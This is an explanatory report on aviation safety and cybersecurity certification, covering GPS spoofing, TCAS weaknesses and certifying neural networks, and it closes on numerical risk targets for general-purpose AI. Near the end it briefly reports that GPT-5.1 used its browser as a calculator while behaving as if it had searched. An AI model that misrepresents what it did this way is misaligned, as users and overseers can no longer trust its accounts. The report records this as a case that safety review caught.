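If the threat level is too high, engineers add security measures. The flight control computers might accept only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and only while the aircraft is on the ground. The airline might keep the laptops locked away and off the internet. Engineers then reassess the threat level with these measures in place.

Security measures can contain mistakes too, so DO-356A sets security assurance levels from 0 to 3. The level rises with the severity of the threat condition that a measure guards against, much as software levels do. The team has to show that the signature check meets its requirements, and also have people try to get altered software past it. DO-356A calls this refutation. If anyone succeeds, the protection is inadequate, but if everyone fails, there may still be a way through that the testers did not find in the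 time they had.

| | Safety assessment | Security process |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failures, errors and outside events such as lightning | People who interfere with the electronics on purpose |
| Harmful result | Failure condition | Threat condition |
| Severity | Five classes | The same five classes |
| Likelihood | Average probability per flight hour for the worst classes | Judged level of threat |
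| Rigour of development | Levels E to A | Security assurance levels 0 to 3 |
| Typical tests | Whether the system meets its requirements | The same, plus attempts to defeat the protections |

The two processes exchange results throughout a project. Security engineers start from the functions and failure conditions that the safety engineers have identified, and ask whether an attacker could cause those failures. They also look for effects that no ordinary failure would produce, such as several displays showing the same plausible but false reading. Their security measures become requirements for the aircraft's systems, and safety engineers have to check that these measures don't make the aircraft less safe. For example, a computer that locks after three wrong passwords would keep out an intruder, but it might also keep out a crew that needs it.

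A wrong severity class does as much damage here as it did with MCAS, because the safety and security processes both use it. The security process also requires a judgment about the level of threat, which is less stable. A component's failure rate may stay the same for decades, but an attack that needed a laboratory when the aircraft was certified may need only cheap radio equipment ten years later. Engineers cannot tell from service records that their judgment is out of date until someone attacks the aircraft or a researcher publishes a method.

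### The rules in Europe and the United States

In July 2020, EASA added a security paragraph, CS 25.1319, to its specifications for large aeroplanes. Applicants must protect the aircraft's equipment, systems and networks from intentional unauthorized electronic interactions that could harm safety. To do so, they must show that they have identified and assessed the security risks and reduced them as necessary. They must consider the systems together as well as separately, because an attack on one can spread to another. EASA took the wording from an expert group that had advised the FAA, and made similar changes for engines, propellers, helicopters and small aeroplanes.

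CS 25.1319 covers the aircraft, but some of the aircraft's protections depend on outside organisations. If a manufacturer loses control of its software signing key, the signature check no longer protects any aircraft that relies on that key. The European Union's information security rules, known as Part-IS, cover these organisations. The rules have applied to design and production companies and airport operators since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and others since February 2026. Each organisation has to look for information security risks that could affect aviation safety, protect itself against them, and detect and report incidents.

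The United States has no general rule equivalent to CS 25.1319. Since the 787, the FAA has handled security through special conditions, issuing 68 sets from 2013 to 2022. An applicant generally has to isolate or protect the aircraft from unauthorized access, prevent harmful changes to the systems needed for safe flight, and give operators procedures for maintaining these protections.

In August 2024 the FAA proposed to turn these conditions into a permanent rule. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) would add section 25.1319, with substantially the same requirements and the same accepted methods, including the RTCA standards. The agency expected to save about 170 staff hours for each set of conditions it no longer had to write, or roughly $92,000 a year in total. Helicopters and small aeroplanes would stay under their existing rules.

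The proposal contains no probability target and no counterpart to the ban on single failures. The FAA expected applicants to rely on "single or multilayered protection mechanisms" or on controls over how people work, so a single strong barrier might be enough even for a catastrophic threat condition. The FAA would decide whether an applicant had done enough.

The change has been slow. The expert group delivered its unanimous recommendations in 2016, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to consider them. On 1 June 2026, Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. The rule was still a proposal in mid-July, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

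In the meantime, applicants get their requirements case by case. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), published on 1 June, covers a Honeywell modification that connects older Boeing 757s to outside networks. It requires protection from "all adverse impacts on safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness". Taken literally, this is a worst-case guarantee, which no calculation of averages could satisfy. In practice, the applicant writes a risk assessment, FAA engineers review the design and any proposed protections, and the applicant tests them on a prototype. The decision that an aircraft meets the condition rests on judgment.

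The delay in adopting the rule probably matters less for safety than for consistency. Special conditions already impose most of the same requirements on new airliners, but the FAA warned that using them repeatedly could lead to criteria that differ from one project to the next. Congress has also asked for more than the 2024 proposal contains. A law passed that year gave the FAA exclusive authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft and told it to set up a process for regularly checking aircraft software for signs of compromise.

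### False satellite navigation signals

The most common interference with aircraft affects satellite navigation signals and doesn't involve breaking into a computer. These signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft, so a stronger transmitter on the ground can drown them out, which is called jamming, or imitate them, which is called spoofing. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one may go on reporting a position that looks normal and is wrong.

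OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and others who work on international flights, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. The affected areas included the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the border between India and Pakistan. If the world's airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, averaging 2.5 hours each, the August figure comes to roughly six events per 1,000 flight hours. That is six times the highest rate in the FAA's range for minor failure conditions. Because spoofing is concentrated in certain areas, the rate is higher on some routes, and crews there should expect it.

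Most of these transmitters are probably meant to mislead drones and missiles in or near conflict zones, not airliners. Airliners are still seriously affected, because many of their systems use the satellite position or the time signal that comes with it. Crews have seen their displayed position jump by many miles and their clocks change. In 2023 a business jet almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance after its navigation failed. Some aircraft have continued to have problems after leaving the affected area, because the false position had corrupted other systems.

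Spoofing also affects the equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, because that equipment compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. A false position can set off an urgent warning to climb while the aircraft is cruising far above any mountain. Crews may then ignore the warnings or switch them off, and have less protection when they come in to land. These warnings have saved many lives, so losing trust in them could do more harm than the navigation errors do.

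In principle, the fault tree for a navigation system can include the loss of the satellite signal. The analysis should assign a probability of 1 to a condition in places where it occurs on almost every flight, even if it hardly ever occurs elsewhere. But many of the affected aircraft were designed when engineers could assume that a plausible signal was genuine.

The security process doesn't clearly cover spoofing either. The FAA's proposal lists satellite navigation data among the possible sources of vulnerability, but its definition of an electronic attack excludes jamming. Pilots mainly deal with spoofing through procedures, such as comparing the satellite position with radio beacons and the aircraft's own motion sensors. These procedures work best when the crew knows in advance where to expect it.

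In the United States, the FAA has identified spoofing and jamming as threats but has not finished assessing the risks or what to do about them. A second audit titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), published in September, also found that the agency could not monitor all such threats in real time. The auditors found another weakness in the text messages that pilots exchange with air traffic control. The systems don't reliably prove who sent a message, so someone could, for example, send a false cancellation of a clearance. The Department of Transportation agreed with all nine recommendations.

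### Weaknesses in the collision-avoidance system

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, has a similar problem. It is the last protection against a mid-air collision if air traffic control and the pilots have both missed the danger. It queries nearby aircraft by radio, uses their replies to work out whether any of them is on a collision course, and issues an instruction to climb or descend if necessary. Pilots are trained to follow these instructions immediately, even if they contradict a controller's.

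In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published two weaknesses that European researchers had found in TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system airliners use. The system doesn't check that a reply comes from a real aircraft, so false signals could make a non-existent aircraft appear on the display and perhaps trigger an instruction to avoid it. On aircraft with older transponders (the radios that answer the system's queries), an attacker posing as a ground station could also lower the system's sensitivity until it stopped giving avoidance instructions.

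CISA considered it unlikely that anyone would exploit these weaknesses outside a laboratory, because the attack requires very specific conditions. Operators can remove the weakness in the sensitivity setting by installing a newer transponder or a newer collision-avoidance system. CISA knew of no fix for the weakness that allows false aircraft. Fixing it would probably require a method for every aircraft to prove its identity to every other, which airlines and regulators around the world would have to agree on.

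Both weaknesses are errors in the requirements rather than the code, like most of the failures that certification has missed, and DO-178C would not reveal either weakness. TCAS does what its designers intended, but they assumed that everyone transmitting on its frequencies is honest. That assumption can fail without an attacker. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received TCAS warnings about aircraft that weren't there. Senator Ted Cruz later told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing equipment against drones nearby, on a frequency close to the one TCAS uses.

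### Isolation and the clean record

For most of their history, airliners needed little protection against hackers because the systems that control the aircraft had little or no connection to outside networks, and anyone who wanted to tamper with them had to get past airport security and into the aircraft. In its special conditions for the Airbus A350, the FAA (2014) noted that network security had played only a relatively minor part in earlier designs.

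Isolation protected older designs well, although the designers often hadn't intended it as a security measure. Connecting an aircraft to outside networks removes that protection. Honeywell's modification of the 757, which entered service in the 1980s, would link what the FAA calls its "previously isolated" systems to airline networks, wireless devices and the internet. The original engineers had no reason to design those systems to withstand hostile messages, so nearly all the protection has to come from new equipment placed between them and those networks.

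Controlling physical access is still an important part of the defence. In 2025 Canada and then the United States ordered owners of certain Bombardier business jets to fit locks on network connections. According to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), the American order affects 1,313 aircraft at an estimated cost of $887 each, or less than $1.2 million in all. Owners had until 4 September 2026 to comply. A lock is cheap and easy to inspect, and it makes an attack much harder for a stranger, but it does nothing against a mechanic with the key or an already infected laptop.

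When an aircraft's security depends partly on its operator, the airline must run a network security programme that controls access to the aircraft's systems and software and sets out how staff will detect and respond to intrusions. When the FAA approves such a design, it relies partly on work the airline will do for decades afterwards, much as it relies on maintenance checks to find latent failures.

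GAO said in July 2026, as it had in October 2020, that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's avionics, the electronic systems used to fly it. This record is encouraging, but it can't support claims about the future the way failure-free flight hours can. It may mean that the protections work, that few people have seriously tried, or that some intrusions went unnoticed. Much of the record also comes from aircraft with far fewer connections than those entering service now.

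The July audit found that the FAA's certification process, including its special conditions, followed all the key practices the auditors had identified for managing cybersecurity risk. That is an improvement on 2020, when they found the agency had not fully adopted key practices for overseeing avionics security. The auditors compared procedures with good practice but did not test whether certified aircraft could withstand an attack.

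Little evidence of that kind is public. In 2017 an official at the US Department of Homeland Security said his team had got into the systems of a parked Boeing 757 the year before, using radio communications and without help from anyone on board. Boeing, which had watched the test, said the team had not hacked the flight controls. The details are classified, so outsiders can't tell how far the team got or what stopped it.

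It makes sense to keep such results secret, because a published weakness may help attackers long before every airline has fixed it. But secrecy also prevents aviation security from relying on the open investigation of failures that has improved aviation safety so much. Outsiders can read in detail why MCAS failed, but they mostly have to trust that an aircraft's network protections are strong.

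## What it takes to certify machine learning in aircraft

In the systems described so far, programmers wrote every instruction to meet a written requirement. In machine learning, engineers collect examples and a computer adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match them. The model is often a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum to the next layer, usually only if it is positive.

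Manufacturers want neural networks for tasks that nobody can write rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image. They also want them as small, fast substitutes for calculations that take too much memory or time on an aircraft's computers.

### What breaks without written rules

Suppose a network has to find the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The team can write a high-level requirement, such as locating the runway to within a few metres, but not the low-level requirements that DO-178C expects at Level C and above, because nobody knows which weights make a runway recognisable. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explained in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret the weights, which limits how far engineers can trace them to requirements. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all have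 an interest in getting such systems approved.

The network's behaviour comes from its training data. If the training images include few wet runways at night, the network may miss one even though every line of the program that runs it is correct. That program is short and mostly multiplies and adds, so a team can develop it under DO-178C in the usual way, but doing so provides very little evidence about whether the network will find the runway.

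Structural coverage has the same problem. In the spoiler program described earlier, an untested condition pointed to a missing test or a missing requirement. A network sends nearly every input through the same multiplications, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues noted.

In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code in their networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons. Neuron coverage is therefore harder to achieve than code coverage, but in 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of its inputs that the network got wrong. A year later, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage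 detected fewer defects, looked less natural and made the network favour certain answers.

The experiments didn't use aircraft systems, but the likely reason for the results applies to them too. An engineer can look up what an unexecuted condition in a written program is for. An inactive neuron doesn't usually stand for a particular situation, such as fog, so activating it doesn't show that the tests have covered any such situation.

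### Learning assurance

Europe's proposed substitute is learning assurance, which EASA set out in a Concept Paper on machine learning, currently at Issue 02 (March 2024). Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that a team has corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well enough on inputs it has never seen. The Concept Paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

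Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model, which turns the drawing into a W.

The work starts with the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is approved to work. For the runway camera, this might cover distance, approach angle, daylight, rain and types of runway. The team then has to derive a matching domain for the network. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned part.

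The data must then represent the whole domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking how much data falls in each. With three conditions, each split into ten ranges, there are 1,000 boxes, and 100 images per box would take 100,000 images. With ten conditions there are 10 billion boxes, and 100 images per box would take a trillion images. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes this as a significant engineering hurdle. The method also can't reveal conditions that nobody listed, such as fresh paint on the runway, because there are no boxes for them.

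The team has to keep the training and test data independent. Images from one landing can easily end up in both sets by accident, which makes the network look better than it is. The team also has to check that each example is labeled correctly and record how it produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final weights.

Next comes generalization, the ability to perform well on new inputs. EASA asks for quantifiable bounds on it. One standard bound uses *n* independent test examples and holds with probability 1 − δ:

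true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

If the network gets 1% of 100,000 test images wrong, its true error rate is below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. If it makes no errors, the earlier calculation for failure-free testing gives a tighter limit of about 3 in 100,000. Both results assume that the test images are independent and that each kind of image is as common in the test as in service. Frames from the same landing are not independent, so 100,000 frames from 100 landings are closer to 100 independent examples than to 100,000.

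Robustness means that the model also behaves acceptably when inputs are noisy, slightly altered or unusual. EASA wants evidence of robustness across the whole domain, including edge cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that statistical tests can't provide this on their own, because no finite set of tests can certify every input in a very large space. A network may be right on two nearby test inputs and wrong on an input between them.

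Finally, the team has to move the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware and show that this hasn't made it worse. Even a change in how the hardware rounds numbers can alter some outputs. If the manufacturer later changes the hardware, it has to work out which evidence to produce again.

In service, operators have to monitor the model for declining performance. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explained that organisations would have to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records. The model may not keep learning in flight. Its developers can retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change, which prevents thousands of aircraft from each ending up with a slightly different design.

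### What the frameworks cover

EASA classifies AI systems by how much people are involved. At Level 1, the system helps people find information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E.

The frameworks also distinguish between supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer; unsupervised learning, where the model looks for patterns in examples that have no answers attached; and reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and error. The table shows what the main documents cover and their status in autumn 2026.

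| Document | Status | Learning | Human role | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in 2024, not binding | Mainly supervised, completed before use | Levels 1 and 2 | No Level A or B items at first |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting EASA's replies to comments | Supervised and unsupervised, completed before use | Levels 1 and 2 | Limited at first |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due at the end of 2026 | Supervised, completed before use | Outside its scope | Level C at most |
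| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, not a set of rules | Models that don't change in use come first | Advice to pilots comes first | Low criticality, such as Level D, comes first |

EASA justifies the limit on criticality by the lack of operational experience and accepted methods. The testing arithmetic described earlier also supports the limit. If a system gives one piece of advice per flight hour, its maker could perhaps collect the 300,000 independent examples needed for a major failure condition, the worst that Level C covers, but not the 3 billion needed for a catastrophic one.

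EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and add the general requirements to the regulations for each area of aviation. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that the second was still to come. Aircraft designers therefore can't work out from the first proposal alone exactly how the new requirements will fit into CS-25.

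In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper that adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules). EASA's wider plans for AI include large language models, but Issue 02 doesn't cover them.

The industry standard is also late. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing it as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A collection of worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

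The delay matters because EASA wants to use the standard in its own rulemaking. Raising the limit on criticality may take longer than publishing the first edition, since the committee hasn't agreed on even initial guidance for Levels A and B.

### The FAA's approach

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA prefers to apply existing rules to real projects first and write general guidance later. It starts with "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, rather than "learning" models, which continue to change. It also wants the first applications to be ones where a mistake does little harm.

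For example, Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function uses a small neural network to suggest an efficient altitude to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The software is Level D. Collins described the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how to show compliance and recorded this in an issue paper, the FAA's usual document for settling a new certification question. The network got no easier treatment for being only one component of a larger program.

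Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the FAA is uneasy about ED-324 because it focuses on how a team develops a model rather than on the model that will fly. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model and provide evidence that it meets them. These requirements would cover, among other things, the model's expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

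The FAA has a good point, because a review of ordinary software can show why a particular line of code is there, while even a perfect record of a network's training shows only how the weights came about and not how the network will behave in rain. But tests of the finished model depend on the test data, and process evidence is the main reason to trust those data, so a regulator needs both. It is harder to decide how much to trust results that have to come from a sample.

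### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

Engineers have gone beyond sampling for some small networks. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from the family meant to succeed TCAS. Its designers scored each possible manoeuvre in advance for a huge number of situations and stored the scores in tables. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in about a thousandth of the space.

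The version that researchers later examined has 45 networks, one for each combination of the system's previous advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

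Each neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If an engineer knew which neurons output zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a computer could easily check whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But 300 neurons allow 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, about 10<sup>90</sup>. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that starts without assuming which neurons output zero and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes it as the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks.

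Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each property covers every combination of the five inputs within stated ranges. The table shows five of the ten.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "no action" is never the worst-rated option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
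| If the other aircraft is far enough away, the network advises no action | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in the time allowed | — |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises the same or no action | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original tables. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The proof attempt therefore confirmed a fault that testing had found. Where Reluplex completed a proof, it ruled out violations, which no amount of simulation could do.

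Most of the ten properties concern a single network out of 45, and a proof about one network doesn't apply to the others. The proofs also cover one decision at a time and don't show that two aircraft following a series of instructions will miss each other. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, and although the researchers kept the rounding errors small, the results fall slightly short of strict mathematical proof. People still had to choose the properties, so a dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit could remain.

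ACAS Xu is also an unusually favourable case. Its network has only five inputs, and the tables supply the intended answer for any situation. The Collins altitude function has a similar advantage because it replaces an existing algorithm. The runway camera's network takes perhaps a million pixel values per input and has no table of correct answers. Nobody can write down exactly which sets of pixel values show a runway, so it's unclear what a proof should establish.

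### A fallback around the network

If engineers can prove that a network is right in most situations but not all, they can use it only where the proof succeeded. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed this approach for ACAS Xu. Engineers divide the possible inputs into small boxes and check, for each box, whether every option the network could choose is one that the original tables would also choose there. The aircraft uses the network in the boxes that pass and falls back on the corresponding part of the tables in the rest.

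If the check fails in 5% of the boxes and the tables are evenly spread, the aircraft must carry about 100 megabytes of tables plus a few megabytes of networks, about a twentieth of the original size. A network error in a box that failed the check does no harm, because the aircraft never uses the network there. The program that chooses between table and network only looks up a box, so a team can develop it as ordinary software under DO-178C.

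This is a better fallback than relying on a pilot to notice a wrong answer in a few seconds, as the MCAS accidents showed. It is less certain to make a learned component acceptable in a function above Level C. EASA does not allow a lower assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to show that the system's safety doesn't depend on the network being right.

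The approach also works best when the condition for switching is easy to check. With five numbers, a program can calculate exactly which box an aircraft is in. For the runway camera, the switch would have to detect images unlike anything in the training data, a hard problem that engineers may want to solve with another network. A simpler option is to compare the camera's result with another source, such as the radio beam that guides aircraft to a runway, and ignore the network when the two differ too much, but that protects the aircraft only where the beam is available.

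### Inputs that someone has chosen

Neural networks are particularly vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Since 2013, researchers have shown that carefully chosen changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a network misclassify it.

Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network for this weakness by testing whether small changes to any of five sample inputs could alter the network's advice. For three of the inputs, Reluplex proved that no change up to the largest size tested could alter the advice. For the other two, it found changes that could, but ruled them out at the smallest sizes. Such a proof covers every input within the range, so it holds against an attacker as well as against chance. But it covers only small changes around one point, and checking the whole domain would have taken far more computation.

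A proof also can't protect against an attacker who supplies false but plausible data. As with the TCAS weaknesses described earlier, the attacker could make a non-existent aircraft appear, and a verified network would still advise a turn to avoid it.

EASA's Concept Paper covers inputs chosen by an attacker under information security, separately from learning assurance. It asks applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning adds, including risks to the data sets, reduce those that could affect safety and verify that the protections work. The training data need protection because an attacker who can alter them may be able to plant a fault before the aircraft is built. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggested asking applicants how they will detect cyber threats and misuse after deployment. EASA counts Part-IS, the information security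 rules for aviation organisations, among the regulations that its AI rulemaking affects.

The first edition of the industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, will exclude information security, and its committee agreed to set up a subgroup on it only in July 2025. EUROCAE lists that group's report on security concerns as a draft due at the end of 2026. The report is meant to assess the problem, so a standard method for showing that an airborne neural network withstands adversarial inputs is probably still years away. Until then, applicants will have to work out with the regulator, project by project, how to apply the security process for ordinary avionics to a neural network whose weak points nobody can list.

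## What a numerical safety target would mean for general-purpose AI

Aviation limits failures per flight hour, and an hour of flying exposes people to roughly the same dangers on one airliner as on another. A chatbot that writes poems, corrects programs and answers medical questions has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, so anyone setting a numerical target for it first has to choose a unit.

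### Failures per message

Messages are the easiest thing to count. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* gave OpenAI's own figure of more than 3 billion. Traffic is probably higher now, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

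The table applies aviation's limits to the lower count, treating a message like a flight hour.

| Severity class | Limit | Failures a day in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 2.5 million |
| Major | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 25,000 |
| Hazardous | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 250 |
| Catastrophic | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 2.5 |

A single catastrophic failure condition that just met the limit would occur about 900 times a year. In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier, it would occur less than once in 300 years. To make the chatbot's failure as rare per year, the limit would have to be about 3 × 10<sup>-15</sup> per message, 300,000 times stricter.

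Such a strict limit may not be necessary, because bad answers don't always lead to harm. Many people who receive dangerous instructions will ignore them or fail to carry them out. But setting a looser limit would require estimating how often bad answers do lead to harm, and the developer usually can't see what users do after the conversation.

Heavy traffic makes testing easier. Supporting a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per message with 95% confidence takes 3 billion messages without a failure, which ChatGPT receives in about 29 hours. Nobody can read 3 billion messages, so another program would have to look for the failures. If that program raised a false alarm once in a million messages, people would have a manageable 3,000 cases to check, but they would never see the failures it missed. The stricter limit would take about 1,000 years of traffic to test.

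### Agent-hours and years of deployment

Messages are a poor unit for measuring the failure rate of agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers and programming software to carry out long tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single request to OpenAI's own agents can set off hundreds of actions. An hour of an agent's work is more like a flight hour, but the amount of work done in that hour depends on the speed of the computers. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious failure. The failure rate is then 3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. On computers that run the same agent ten times faster, the rate is 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour.

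Another option is a limit per year of deployment, like the nuclear industry's limits per reactor-year. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought that 12 months might suit the business cycle, but pointed out that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm might fall outside the period. They also noted that American nuclear rules consider people within 1 or 50 miles of a plant, while a model's users can do harm anywhere.

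A yearly limit suits the worst harms better than a limit per message, because the number of failures it allows doesn't grow with traffic. If use doubles, the developer has to halve the failure rate per message to stay within the limit. However, each company has only a few major models in service at a time, so it can't learn the yearly rate of rare disasters by counting them.

### Who decides how bad a failure is

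Aviation's severity classes mostly concern deaths, injuries and the condition of the aircraft. A general-purpose model can contribute to fraud, bad medical decisions, emotional distress, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and no agreed scale covers them all. Bloomfield and Rushby called the choice of tolerable risk a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risks and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the regulator to publish how it makes such decisions.

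Aviation's severity classes also apply to one event at a time. The limit for minor failures would allow 2.5 million of them a day, even if each upset someone. Bloomfield and Rushby warned that minor risks may become intolerable when repeated at vast scale, so an AI target would probably need to limit total harm as well as single events.

Copying another industry's target doesn't settle what AI's should be, because those targets differ so much. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cited a survey in which the acceptable probability ranged from 10<sup>-6</sup> a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 10<sup>-11</sup> for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Maritime regulators more systematically worked out how much benefit should justify a given risk, measuring benefit by aviation companies' revenues. Revenue is a worse measure for AI, because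 it may leave out benefits such as scientific advances.

Many of the harms also happen without AI. Koessler and colleagues preferred to limit the absolute increase in harm that a model causes, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The baseline for measuring that increase is harder to choose. If each company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each can call its contribution small while the total harm keeps growing.

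### Listing failures without a list of functions

Aircraft engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions, but Bloomfield and Rushby argued that the maker of a general-purpose model can hardly do the same, because it doesn't know where people will use the model or what safeguards will surround it. The companies that build products with the model would have to list the functions of their own applications. That works for a tool that summarises insurance claims, but not for a public chatbot that accepts any request.

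*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposed starting from features of the model instead. Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries developed, traces the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely each one is. In the adapted method, assessors examine a model's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect, then combine their estimates in a report card. This should stop assessors from examining only the most discussed dangers, but it can't show that they have found them all. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the classical method assumes people can identify most failures in advance. It called this a poor fit for language models, which can produce wrong answers that look right and whose decision-making is opaque.

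OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, a failure that nobody had listed. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, later showed that an automated review of simulated conversations would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release. Such reviews can add to the list, but catching one fairly common failure is little evidence that they would find rare ones.

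As in aviation, assessors could loosen a target by dividing the list of failure conditions more finely. US rocket launch rules avoided a similar problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A combined limit would suit AI better than separate ones, since nobody knows how many failure conditions a general-purpose model has.

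### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguished two ways to set a limit. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by stating how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold requires more safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as give useful help with a biological weapon.

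"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk thresholds would let companies compare different dangers in the same units and commit to a limit before seeing the results. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and a fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. The paper argues that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

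To make low estimates harder to produce, they suggested asking separate assessors about each step of an attack. This raises the same problem with independence that aviation has. Suppose a biological attack has five steps, and assessors give a group a 10% chance of completing each. Multiplying gives 1 in 100,000. But a group that completes the first step is probably unusually capable. If it then has a 50% chance at each of the other four, the result is about 1 in 160. The assessors would have to estimate the chance of completing each step assuming the group had completed the earlier ones.

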